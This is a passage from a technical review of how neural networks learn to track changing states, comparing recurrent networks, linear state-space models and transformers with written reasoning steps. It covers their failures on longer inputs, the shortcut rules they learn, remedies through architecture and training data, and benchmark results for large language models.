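To observe the correction directly, Chung and colleagues added random noise to the memory at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same inputs. The difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within a few dozen steps in the two state-dependent models, but grew in the token-gated network. It shrank in the Mamba models too, but only because these models reduce everything in memory over time, including the differences between states.

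The researchers also compared R, the average distance of a memory from the centre of its state, with M, the smallest distance between the centres of two states. When R/M reaches 1/2, a memory at distance R from its own centre may be equally close to another centre. On the three-object task, the time at which a model crossed this threshold strongly predicted the length at which it failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The failures came later, when the ratio was about 0.97. This is good evidence for drift, since the models lost accuracy as their states became harder to separate.

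Nonlinear networks can drift too. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested them on strings of a million. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on one task, and much earlier on a task that required remembering the first symbol. Simple recurrent networks trained with noise in their activations stayed at 100% accuracy, and after a small disturbance their activations returned to the correct cluster within a few steps.

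Looped transformers also carry a state from one pass to the next. Liang and colleagues trained them to follow chains of up to 11 relations between people or things, with labels only for the final answer. Each relation permuted the possible answers, so the networks couldn't rely on only the last few relations, as Kohli and colleagues' early networks did.

In one design, the network makes a pass for each item in the input and stores the current person or thing at a marker after the last relation. Its final accuracy was 100% with 11 relations, 70.3% with 19 and 1.6% with 29. This fall is much steeper than it would be if every relation had the same chance of causing an error, in which case 70.3% at 19 relations would imply about 58% at 29.

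To find out what had gone wrong, Liang and colleagues compared the network's answers on 64 pairs of inputs. The longer input in each pair consisted of the shorter one's 19 relations followed by 10 more, so the correct intermediate answers for relations 12 to 19 were the same in both. The network got 84.0% of these answers right in the shorter inputs but only 5.5% in the longer ones.

The researchers then reran the longer input, but just before one of these relations was due, they replaced the activations at the marker with those from the shorter input. Accuracy on that step rose from 5.5% to 83.6%. The positions holding the first 19 relations had the same activations in both inputs, so the problem was in the state stored at the marker. The marker could attend to the 10 later relations before the network needed them, and they had evidently disturbed that state.

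This result separates the effect of input length from that of the number of updates. If errors only accumulated from one update to the next, the network should do equally well on the first 19 relations in both inputs. In separate tests on unmodified inputs, the first mistake came on average around the thirteenth relation in inputs with 19 relations and around the eighth, well within the training length, in those with 29.

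The network also rarely recovered from a mistake. With 19 relations, 21 of 64 runs contained a mistake before the last intermediate answer. Two of those runs later produced a correct intermediate answer, but neither stayed correct. With 29 relations, all 64 runs contained a mistake and none recovered. For this task, the probability of making no mistake therefore predicts final accuracy better than the two-state formula, in which mistakes often cancel.

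In another looped design, each intermediate answer has its own position. Liang and colleagues found that after several more passes, a probe could still read an answer from the activations with 96.9% accuracy, but the network could hardly use it. When they copied such an old state to a new position, the average probability of the correct next answer was 0.04, compared with 0.65 for a freshly computed state.

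### What the shape of a curve can show

On a two-state task, a researcher can check whether the error rate is constant. If a is the accuracy after T updates, the formula for accumulated errors gives

ln(2a − 1) = T ln(1 − 2e)

A plot of ln(2a − 1) against T should then be a straight line. A sudden drop would suggest that the network has run out of layers, that it has reached unfamiliar positions, or that its memory has drifted too far. Changing the network or its training can help distinguish these causes. An extra layer should roughly double the length a scan can cover, whereas longer training sequences should move a drop caused by unfamiliar positions.

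The test inputs must also differ only in the way the researcher intends. In *WMIP* (2026), a test of language models, accuracy fell from 44.4% with 3 updates to 0.8% with 100. According to the paper, this drop doesn't isolate the effect of adding updates, because the test used different problems at each length and counted updates to things the question didn't ask about. One model also reached its output limit in every answer, so its scores partly measured how much it wrote.

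Good accuracy on long inputs does not prove step-by-step tracking either. In another task used by Liang and colleagues, each update multiplies the state by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed divisor. When the divisor is 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so much of the earlier history stops mattering. Networks generalised to longer inputs on this version, but the researchers could only weakly recover many of the earlier intermediate states.

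An exact method carried out imprecisely also loses accuracy as inputs get longer, so a decline does not prove that a network uses a heuristic. The two can produce identical accuracy curves. Suppose a parity task has a rare extra symbol that flips the state and makes up one in a thousand of the symbols in the input. One network ignores this symbol but handles all others correctly. Another applies the full rule but makes a random error on one update in a thousand. The first is wrong whenever the rare symbol has appeared an odd number of times, and the second whenever it has made an odd number of errors, so both have an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/2 (0.998)^T after T symbols.

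The two networks are easy to tell apart on short inputs. When the rare symbol appears once in a three-symbol string, the first network is always wrong and the second is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

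## Which changes to training or architecture stop the substitution?

A heuristic survives training when it is easier for a network to learn than the true rule and causes few errors on the training data. A remedy can make the true rule easier to learn by changing what the network writes down, how its memory works or what it has to predict. It can also change the training data so that the heuristic causes more errors.

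### Writing down each state

A transformer that writes out every intermediate state only has to compute one update at a time. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* on three tasks with 60 states each, including addition modulo 60 and the even permutations of five objects. The network reads the whole input and then writes the state after each step. With this chain of thought, GPT-2-style transformers learned all three tasks almost perfectly, even on sequences with about 100 times as many steps as the model had layers. Looped transformers, and transformers given extra "pause" tokens instead of written states, lost accuracy on longer sequences.

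Zhang and colleagues patched the network's activations to find out how it computes each new state. Most of the computation took place in the small networks that follow attention, especially in the last layers. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of previous state and current input, and 60 of them lead to each next state. The researchers could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a particular state, and each of these neurons was active mainly on the pairs that lead to its state.

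They then compared the sets of active neurons, A and B, for two different prompts. When the prompts lead to the same state, the sets should overlap:

compression = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

When the prompts lead to different states, the sets should be separate:

distinction = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two prompts each activate ten neurons and share nine of them, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. In the trained networks, both measures averaged close to 1 at every step. This is good evidence that the network has learned the table of next states, but weaker evidence that it stores the state, because the prompt already contains the previous state.

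The tests with errors in the written states support this interpretation. An error further back had almost no effect, but an error in the latest written state reduced accuracy on the next one to 1.7%. In these tasks, a correct update of a wrong state always gives another wrong state, so a network that follows the table should fail here. Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Probes suggested that the retrained network recovered the true previous state from its own activations.

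The networks also adapted when the researchers randomly left out some intermediate states during training. Probes on the activations could read the next state and the two after it, with the later states appearing in later layers. This suggests that the networks had learned to combine up to three updates.

Longer inputs were a much bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of up to 20 inputs, without explicit position labels, and counted an answer as correct only if every state the model wrote was right.

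| Inputs | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with chain of thought | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accumulated errors can't explain this drop. If every update had the same small chance of error, accuracy of 99% at 20 inputs would fall only to about 98.5% at 30. The table of next states is the same at every length, so the network must be failing at something that changes with length, such as finding the right input for the current step. Changing the training data helped with gaps and errors, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer inputs need a different remedy.

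### A better format for the written states

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) argue in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the format of the chain of thought matters. They proved, in an idealised model of training, that transformers with standard position encodings that write with a fixed set of symbols can be guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. This probably excludes the five-object permutation problem. A transformer can represent a solution with a chain of thought, but it isn't guaranteed to learn one that works on longer inputs.

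They identify two operations that cause trouble. The first is copying an item from an arbitrary place in the input, for which they add signposts, unique labels that the network can match between the input and its own output. The second is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, which resembles the flip-flop task. For this, they use a value-change format, in which the network records each change as an old value and a new one.

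Suppose box A starts with a cat, and the record then contains "cat to dog", "dog to cat" and "cat to dog". The network can find the current value by counting:

balance = 1 if the box started with this value, otherwise 0, plus changes into it, minus changes out of it

The balance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the cat and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for the dog, so the box now holds the dog. The network doesn't need the order of the changes to compute this. Counting this way was a heuristic for the cups, but it is exact here because a value can't enter the same box twice without leaving in between.

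Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to 30 steps and tested them on inputs of up to 60. On parity, the usual format, which gives the current parity after every bit, failed on longer inputs. The value-change format, which adds an entry only when the parity flips, worked up to twice the training length. In tracking five objects through a series of swaps, signposts alone extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the value-change format improved it further.

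The researchers looked for the first error in each answer on a simpler version of the task, in which five boxes hold only cats and dogs. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors. At longer lengths, however, wrong state updates, where the network named the right swap but then wrote the wrong contents, became the most common error both in the usual format and in the one with signposts alone. These errors stayed rare in the value-change format.

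This makes the neuron groups less reassuring, since a network can have an accurate table of next states and still apply it to the wrong items. But the two studies used different tasks. In the 60-state tasks, each state is a single symbol, while in the box tasks a state takes several symbols and the same animal can appear more than once.

The improvement also required training the networks on the positions they would need for longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues did this by starting the position numbers and signposts at random points. They reported the three best runs for each format, selected using a validation set that included longer inputs. With a training length of 50, the five-object task was still difficult, and only one run with both changes generalised. The researchers suspect that the networks needed more training.

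### Why parity needs a change of sign

Recurrent networks don't need to write anything down, but a linear recurrent network's memory can change only in certain ways. In a diagonal model, each number h in the memory changes separately:

h → λh + b

Both λ and b can depend on the input. The values of λ are the eigenvalues of the update.

Suppose that each 1 in a bit string changes h to λh + b, with λ = 0.5, b = 1 and h starting at 0. A run of ones gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The parity alternates, but h only rises towards 2, and its values get closer together until the network can't distinguish odd from even. With λ = 1 and b = 1, h counts the ones, so the network would have to classify ever larger numbers as odd or even, which eventually exceeds any fixed precision. With λ = −1, b = 0 and a starting value of 1, h alternates between 1 for even parity and −1 for odd.

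The values of λ in Mamba lie between 0 and 1. Negative Mamba extends the range down to −1, which is enough for parity. Counting modulo 3 or 6 needs complex values of λ, which rotate a point around a circle. With a rotation of 120°, for example, the point returns to its starting position after three steps. Another model, AUSSM, uses only rotations.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that at finite precision, one diagonal layer can track a group only if the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The proof shows that state values that shrink, grow or drift can't be used to track a group, which leaves only rotations. Suppose one input reverses the state h around 0, giving −h, and another reverses it around 1, giving 2 − h. Applying them in that order gives h + 2, so repeating the pair moves h further away each time. To avoid this, all the rotations must share a centre,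 and rotations around the same centre give the same result in any order.

A second layer makes some order-dependent tasks possible. The two-layer solution for three objects works like the toy car described earlier. The first layer reverses the sign of a number to record the direction, and the second rotates by 120° one way or the other depending on that sign. In general, k diagonal layers can track a group if and only if it can be split into k parts within which order doesn't matter. No number of diagonal layers is enough for five objects.

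The researchers trained models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence on which each model had over 90% accuracy, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the model didn't reach 100 inputs.

| Task | Mamba | Negative Mamba | AUSSM | Nonlinear RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | – / – | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 200 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
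| Counting modulo 6 | – / – | – / – | 940 / 100 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Counters modulo 2 and 4 together | – / – | – / 360 | 200 / – | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Counting modulo 60 | – / – | – / – | 240 / – | – / – |
| Three objects | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Even permutations of five objects | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

The one-layer results mostly agree with the theory. A second layer helped Negative Mamba with the two counters, because a counter modulo 4 can be built from two counters modulo 2. But two-layer AUSSM failed on three objects, although a solution exists. When the researchers started training close to that solution, the model learned the task and generalised to at least four times the training length, so ordinary training evidently doesn't find the solution. The nonlinear network's failure on the last task also can't be due to a limit on what it can represent. A dash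 in this table therefore doesn't mean that the task is impossible for the model.

On StateBench, the benchmark from the four-level hierarchy, some linear recurrent models with no negative eigenvalues solved the soluble tasks, which include parity. This contradicts the argument about signs. The benchmark's paper attributes the result to rounding, which can make a memory alternate between two values, as in the Gated DeltaNet construction described earlier. Gated DeltaNet's updates mix several stored numbers, whereas Mamba keeps its numbers separate and still failed in the table's experiments despite rounding. Negative eigenvalues are therefore not strictly necessary on a real computer, but they make a solution much simpler.

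### Mixing the numbers in the memory

Tracking several objects is easier if an update can move a value from one place in the memory to another, which a diagonal update can't do. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) compare two ways to mix values in the memory. H-LRU combines each number with its own earlier values. BD-LRU divides the memory into small blocks, and the numbers in each block can affect one another.

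Mixing numbers, even just by reordering them, can produce negative or complex eigenvalues. Swapping two numbers turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which is the same as multiplying by −1, so the swap has a negative eigenvalue. Moving three numbers around a cycle has complex eigenvalues. A block of five numbers can directly represent any permutation of five objects.

Both models solved the two-object task, but H-LRU became less accurate as the number of objects rose from three to five, even though it could use negative and complex eigenvalues. Making it combine more of its earlier values didn't help. BD-LRU solved the task with up to five objects. With blocks of five, it needed only about 200,000 parameters for five objects, about as few as an LSTM. The right eigenvalues are therefore not enough if the memory can't mix its contents in the right way.

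The blocks also have to be trainable. Dubinin and colleagues scale each row of the update so that the absolute values of its weights, including the weight on the new input, add up to 1. This prevents the memory from growing without limit, and it greatly improved performance on a separate compression task. DeltaProduct, a rival model, failed on five objects with limited training data but succeeded with more. These results show which models can learn the task, but they don't show that the learned memory would stay accurate indefinitely, and linear memories of this kind can still drift.

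### Learning from occasional glimpses of the state

Most of these experiments label every state, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) bridges this gap by turning permutations into Python sessions. The commands rearrange the contents of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. Because no printout reveals everything, the network cannot start again from the latest one and ignore all earlier commands.

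The experiment compares DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, with a transformer. Each DeltaNet update has a parameter β. When the update acts on the difference between two stored values, it multiplies that difference by 1 − β. With β = 1, both values become their average, which erases the information about which was which. With β = 2, the difference changes sign, so the values swap. The original DeltaNet limits β to at most 1, and the extended version allows values up to 2.

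Siems and colleagues trained both versions of DeltaNet and a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands, with up to 8 commands between printouts. They then tested the models on 128 commands with a printout every 16 commands. Only the extended DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The two versions of DeltaNet differ in the range of their updates, so this is strong evidence that the range matters here.

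The researchers also traced the extended model's tracking to one head in layer 12, which set β close to 2 for most inputs. Gradually restricting that head's β to the original DeltaNet's range sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect.

The transformers needed more frequent printouts. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, accuracy fell as the gap between printouts grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model failed with any gap.

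The extended DeltaNet may still have difficulty with real programs, because some changes are hidden. For example, if a program swaps a and b only when a random number is below 0.5, the model has to track the probability of each possible state instead of a single state.

Siems and colleagues give an example with three possible states, where states 2 and 3 start with probability 1/2 each. A random step moves half of this probability to state 1, leaving 1/4 in each of the other two. A printout then rules out state 1, so the remaining probabilities should return to 1/2 each. To restore them, the model has to divide by their total, which a linear update can't do. Without the division, the stored values fall to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and after about 150 rounds they are too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. Another way of storing the probabilities avoids this if printouts regularly cover all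 the variables, but not if some are never printed. The examples in this part of the paper are constructed, so they don't show how often trained models fail this way.

### Predicting the next latent state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training signal that requires no extra labels. While the transformer learns to predict the next token, a small second network learns to predict the transformer's final-layer activations at the next position. This second network receives only the current activations and the next token, so training pushes the transformer to put everything relevant from the past into those activations.

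The paper proves that if both predictions are perfect, the activations must contain all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones. This follows from alternating the two predictions. The current activations give the probabilities of the next token, that token and the current activations give the next activations, and so on to the end of the sequence. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because attention can look back at earlier tokens.

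Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 even permutations of five objects and tested them on sequences of 36. The extra signal improved the transformer's accuracy on sequences of up to 12 permutations but not on longer ones. A transformer trained on sequences of 36 also failed, as expected with only two layers. But the small second network scored over 95% on sequences of 36. It used the transformer only to set up its memory for the first token, then made every update itself.

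This result supports recurrence at least as much as the training signal. The network that generalised was the small recurrent one, which the method normally discards after training. In this experiment, the transformer mainly provided good intermediate states for it to learn from.

The benefit to the transformer itself was clearer on the Manhattan taxi routes. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks and again tested whether the transformer predicted the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The extra signal raised the score from 0.65 to 0.71, still well below a perfect 1. With 75% of turns replaced by random detours, it also raised the share of valid journeys from 85% to 95%. But a transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95%, though it scored only 0.64 on the same-intersection test.

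Next-latent prediction also removed a shortcut in a path-finding task. Several separate chains of nodes start from one central node, and the network must write the path to a given destination. In ordinary training, the network is given the correct path up to each point. Once that path has entered a chain, only one link leads onward, so the network can get most of the answer right by looking up the next link, without learning how to choose the chain. With next-latent prediction, transformers solved almost every graph in all three sizes tested. The task isn't strictly state tracking, but the result shows that an extra prediction can discourage a local shortcut even when the training examples stay the same.

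### Training data on which the heuristic fails

If researchers know which heuristic a network has learned, they can add training examples on which that heuristic fails. In the earlier calculation, such examples had almost no effect on the average loss because they made up only one in 100,000. If they make up one in ten, they add 0.69 to the average loss, which is large enough to affect training.

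This worked for the flip-flop transformers, and replacing ordinary relations with permutations likewise removed the suffix rule in the looped transformers.

After difficult examples are added to its training data, a network can still learn another substitute rule. Suppose the data include six-bracket strings such as ")))(((", which have equal counts but start with a closing bracket. Instead of the bracket-counting rule, the network might then learn to require both equal counts and an opening bracket at the start. This new rule accepts half as many strings as counting alone, including all the nested ones. Adding counterexamples that end with an opening bracket could lead the network to check the last bracket too.

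| Rule | Strings accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 20 | 15 |
| Equal counts, starts with an opening bracket | 10 | 5 |
| Equal counts, starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one | 6 | 1 |
| Properly nested | 5 | 0 |

The last heuristic in the table fails on only one string, "())(()". Each round of new data has made the remaining heuristic more accurate and therefore harder to detect. The problem worsens with longer strings, which allow many more such rules.

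A stronger approach is to design data that exclude a whole class of heuristics. With random permutations, for example, no suffix rule works, but a network can still find the parity without tracking the exact state.

Zhang and colleagues split the data to test for a class of input-based shortcuts. They divided the 60 possible inputs into subsets and drew each training sequence from a single subset, then tested on sequences that mixed subsets. Each subset can still produce all 60 states, so the written states weren't new in the test. The transformer with chain of thought generalised perfectly on all three tasks, while the LSTM did not. The transformer's result rules out a method that depends only on patterns in the training inputs, such as the count of ones in parity. The researchers note that other shortcuts could remain, so they then examined the neurons.

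Harder data can also fail to teach the true rule, as in the Cycle Navigation task. Abbe and colleagues' results on graphs suggest that removing every easy clue may leave a transformer with nothing to learn from.

### Change the architecture or the training?

The best evidence for changing the architecture comes from tests on long inputs. Of the two versions of DeltaNet trained on the same code sessions, only the one whose updates could reverse signs kept track of the variables in longer sessions. LSTMs also remained accurate at lengths where transformers that wrote out their states failed completely. More training data of the same length is unlikely to help a model whose memory can't represent the required update.

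Even with a suitable architecture, training may not find the true rule. A two-layer AUSSM can represent the three-object task but failed to learn it. The LSTM that failed on mixed inputs had been perfect on inputs like those in training. In Cycle Navigation, recurrent networks did no better than transformers. These failures should be addressed by changing the data or supervision, since the networks could already represent the correct rule or had no known barrier to doing so.

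These changes also have different practical drawbacks. Nonlinear recurrent networks are slower to train because they can't process all the steps in parallel. Writing out the states makes every answer longer, and someone has to decide what to write, which is much harder for a real program than for a list of swaps. Targeted data don't change the model's speed, but researchers have to know which heuristic they want to exclude.

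When a task requires handling long inputs, the evidence favours starting with an architecture that can maintain and update the state. If the network can represent the task but fails even at lengths it was trained on, changing the data or supervision is a better first step. Partial printouts of the state are particularly useful supervision because they reveal enough to guide training while still requiring the network to use earlier input.

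## Do large language models substitute easier questions too?

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and learned a single task. Large language models learn from ordinary text and code, where many questions depend on only a few of the changes described, so training may do little to make them track every change. Researchers have found one clear case of substitution inside pretrained models, involving objects that someone removes from boxes. For the largest commercial models, they have found only that accuracy falls on long inputs, which could have several causes.

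### Gathering the updates at the end

Tang and colleagues examined how CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B solve the task with seven boxes, without any extra training or written steps. They investigated whether the models update every box as they read or collect information about only the relevant box after the question appears.

To find out, Tang and colleagues trained two probes for each of 100 possible objects. A global probe predicted which box held the object, if any, and a local probe predicted whether the object was in the box named in the question. Both read the activations at the last word before the answer, such as "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". So they also scored the probes on just the objects the text mentioned.

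On those objects, the local probes for CodeLlama-13B were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The global probes stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes could easily detect whether the text had mentioned an object. The activations therefore contained information about objects in every box, but a linear probe couldn't reliably identify which box each object was in.

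The contents of the queried box after the first operation became readable in about the same layers as its final contents, but with lower accuracy. This is the expected result if the model combines all the operations on the box in parallel. If it applied them one at a time in successive layers, the contents after the first operation should become readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

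The permutation networks of Li and colleagues did combine updates layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the wording of the box task. Its operations name the objects they affect, so a model can look up each object directly.

The global probes' failure isn't conclusive, since linear probes also seemed to fail on Othello-GPT until researchers changed the labels. But Tang and colleagues also looked for the updated contents at the operations themselves and couldn't find them.

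A model that combines the relevant operations only after the question appears can still be exact if it combines them correctly. For added objects, the models seem to do something close to this. Some attention heads find where the text assigns an object to the queried box, and others copy the object into the answer. The models handle removals less precisely.

### Removing an object from everywhere

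To list the contents of Box 3, a model has to check whether an operation has removed an object from Box 3. Tang and colleagues found that the models tend to check instead whether an operation has removed the object from any box.

They first compared the model's scores for possible answers with and without a removal in the text. A removal lowered the object's rank among the possible answers even when the removal involved a different box from the one in the question.

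They then looked for a signal that marks an object as removed, which they call a remove tag. Probes could read the tag at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing it at the object's name in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number didn't. The model was therefore using a tag attached to the object alone, although a more specific one was readable at the box number.

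In the original dataset, no object is in two boxes at once, so removing an object from one box removes it from all of them. Answering the broader question therefore always gives the right answer, so no number of test problems from that dataset could reveal the substitution. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 problems for each of three situations in which the substitution should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

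| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the box named in the removal | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

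The two-pill case is the fairest test. Telling someone to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one is odd, and a reader might assume the writer named the wrong box. With two pills, the instruction is clear, and CodeLlama-13B still left out the remaining pill more than half the time.

The tag also explains many of these errors. When Tang and colleagues erased it in the problems a model had got wrong, the missing object returned in 59% to 74% of cases in the first two situations. They report the best result from any single layer, so these figures are somewhat favourable to the explanation.

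The broader question fits the smaller model's behaviour better than the larger one's. Llama-3.1-70B almost always recognised that the peach had come back, so it doesn't exclude every object that the text has ever described as removed. It also made fewer errors than the smaller model in the other situations, but there it still often applied the removal to the wrong box.

Collecting information in parallel should cause more trouble when an operation doesn't name the objects it moves. For example, if the text says to swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, a model can't find what is now in Box 1 just by looking up the sentences that mention Box 1. It also needs to know what Box 2 held just before the swap, which may depend on an earlier swap with Box 3. Tang and colleagues didn't include such operations, but a later experiment used only these.

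### Swaps with and without written steps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem put the letters A to D in four boxes and listed 2 to 24 swaps. The models either gave only the final arrangement or wrote out the arrangement after every swap.

Without written steps, some models could handle two swaps, and the best was right 58% of the time. With four or more swaps, the 12 models that were reasonably good at writing correct steps averaged 4.1% accuracy, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among all 24 arrangements.

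These models did not seem to use the parity heuristic found in the small permutation networks. Every problem had an even number of swaps, so only 12 of the 24 arrangements were possible, and a model that guessed among those 12 could have scored about 8.3%. None of the 12 models scored above 5.2% on problems with four or more swaps. Without written steps, the pretrained models seem to have had no useful method for longer problems, exact or heuristic.

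Written steps made a large difference, but a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the steps it wrote. Xin therefore gave each model a partial solution whose last arrangement was wrong, and let it continue.

Suppose the row starts as ABCD and the model must swap positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3. The correct rows after each swap are BACD, BADC and BDAC. The experimenter replaces the first of these with CBAD. A model that updates the written row will continue with CBDA and CDBA. A model that works out the answer from the list of swaps should still finish with BDAC.

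The table shows the results for some of the models after further training to follow instructions. The last column gives the share of edited problems in which both the later steps and the answer followed from the false row.

| Model | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps | Correct with steps, 24 swaps | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.3% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 85.0% | 91% |
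| Qwen3 14B | 3.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 3.7% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 30.0% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0% | 98.3% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 42.0% | 73% |

The better models were clearly updating the latest arrangement they had written. No model with a full breakdown returned to the true sequence of arrangements in more than 6% of its runs. Similarly, in the small GPT-2-style networks of Zhang and colleagues, an error in the latest written state almost always led to an error in the next one.

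The relation with model size is harder to interpret, because a model that makes frequent mistakes can't follow an edit consistently even if it relies on the written row. Xin therefore also did the comparison on only those problems where the model's solution was correct up to the edit. Qwen3 0.6B still followed the edit in only 44% of these, compared with 99.6% for Qwen3 14B. This restriction doesn't fully remove the problem, because the smaller model could still make mistakes after the edit.

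This experiment rules out a heuristic that takes the answer from the swaps alone, at least for the models that almost always followed the edit. It doesn't rule out a second calculation inside the model that has no effect on the answer. The prompts also showed the models a good format, in three worked examples with every arrangement written out. Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

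Written steps can help a model by letting it do more computation or by giving it notes to consult later. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates these roles in agents, which are language models that take a series of actions in an environment. The agents always see the full history of events, while the experimenters vary whether the agents reason and which part of each earlier reply remains visible to them. The study attributes the benefit mainly to computation. This fits the swap results, because the models failed without written steps even though every swap was in the prompt.

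### Is there a limit of about 20 steps?

Some 2026 research suggests that written reasoning becomes unreliable after a few dozen steps or fewer. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) advises against relying on a model for more than about 20 sequential steps if its accuracy per step is below 93%.

This advice follows largely from the way that errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.93, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. More generally, a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of making no mistake over

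n = ln(1/2) / ln p

steps. For p = 0.93, this is about 10 steps. It is about 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. The number 20 is therefore a judgment about how much risk is acceptable at a particular error rate. It isn't a length at which models of this kind must stop working.

In Xin's results, the number of swaps a model can track varies widely between models. If we assume a constant error rate per swap and estimate it from the accuracy at 24 swaps, Gemma 3 4B reaches an even chance of a mistake after about 14 swaps, and Gemma 3 12B after about 970. The second figure is a long extrapolation, and error rates often rise as problems get longer. But the 12B model was right on 98.3% of problems with 24 swaps, so a general limit of 20 steps can't apply to this task.

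The results on one group of problems in the benchmark, labelled D3, are harder to explain by small, independent errors, because every model's accuracy collapsed at five steps. To check whether the wording was responsible, the researchers tested two versions of the prompt on Claude, the only model with any success on D3. Claude got all 20 problems wrong with both versions.

That comparison is weak evidence against an effect of wording. The researchers used 15-step problems, well beyond the point of collapse, where even a large improvement on each step might produce no correct answers. Twenty failures in a row are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Problems with three or four steps would have been a better test.

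In another group of problems, 69.5% of the failures were illegal reassignments, and according to the paper, the main difficulty was keeping track of the state, ahead of arithmetic. This locates the errors in the state updates but doesn't show why they happen.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compared models with and without the ability to run code. The models had to predict the next step in problems of increasing depth, where a random guess would be right one time in 220. Without tools, the accuracy of two Qwen3 thinking models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, fell towards chance as depth increased. With tools, the smaller one stayed highly accurate and the larger one was nearly perfect at greater depths. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 also stayed accurate at large depths when they could use tools. Tools also helped smaller models without thinking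 training, but their accuracy still declined with depth.

The models that succeeded with tools could evidently turn the problem into a correct program, so their failures without tools probably came from carrying out the steps. But the comparison can't show that the architecture limits what the network can compute, because a program removes that limit, if there is one, along with other difficulties such as copying errors and long outputs.

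The theoretical limits on transformers don't predict a ceiling at 20 written steps either, because those limits apply to a single forward pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes.

### The same problem at four levels of difficulty

In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released StateBench to test state tracking in long documents. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. The reader has to remember who has the knife.

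*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes how its benchmark creates problems at each of the hierarchy's four levels. The benchmark starts with a list of updates that includes swaps, such as exchanging the values of a and b when a is 4 and b is 7, then replaces the swaps with easier operations.

| Level | Replacement for the swap | Final values | Results for leading commercial models |
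|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set a to 4 and b to 7 again | a = 4, b = 7 | Strong |
| Aperiodic | Set a to 7 and b to 4 | a = 7, b = 4 | Strong |
| Soluble | Add 3 to a and subtract 3 from b | a = 7, b = 4 | Fall to chance on long inputs |
| General | Swap a and b | a = 7, b = 4 | Fall to chance on long inputs |

The four versions have the same number of variables (2 to 16) and the same number of updates (up to 64,000), at the same points in the sequence. A model that does well on the aperiodic version but badly on the soluble one can't be failing just because the list is long.

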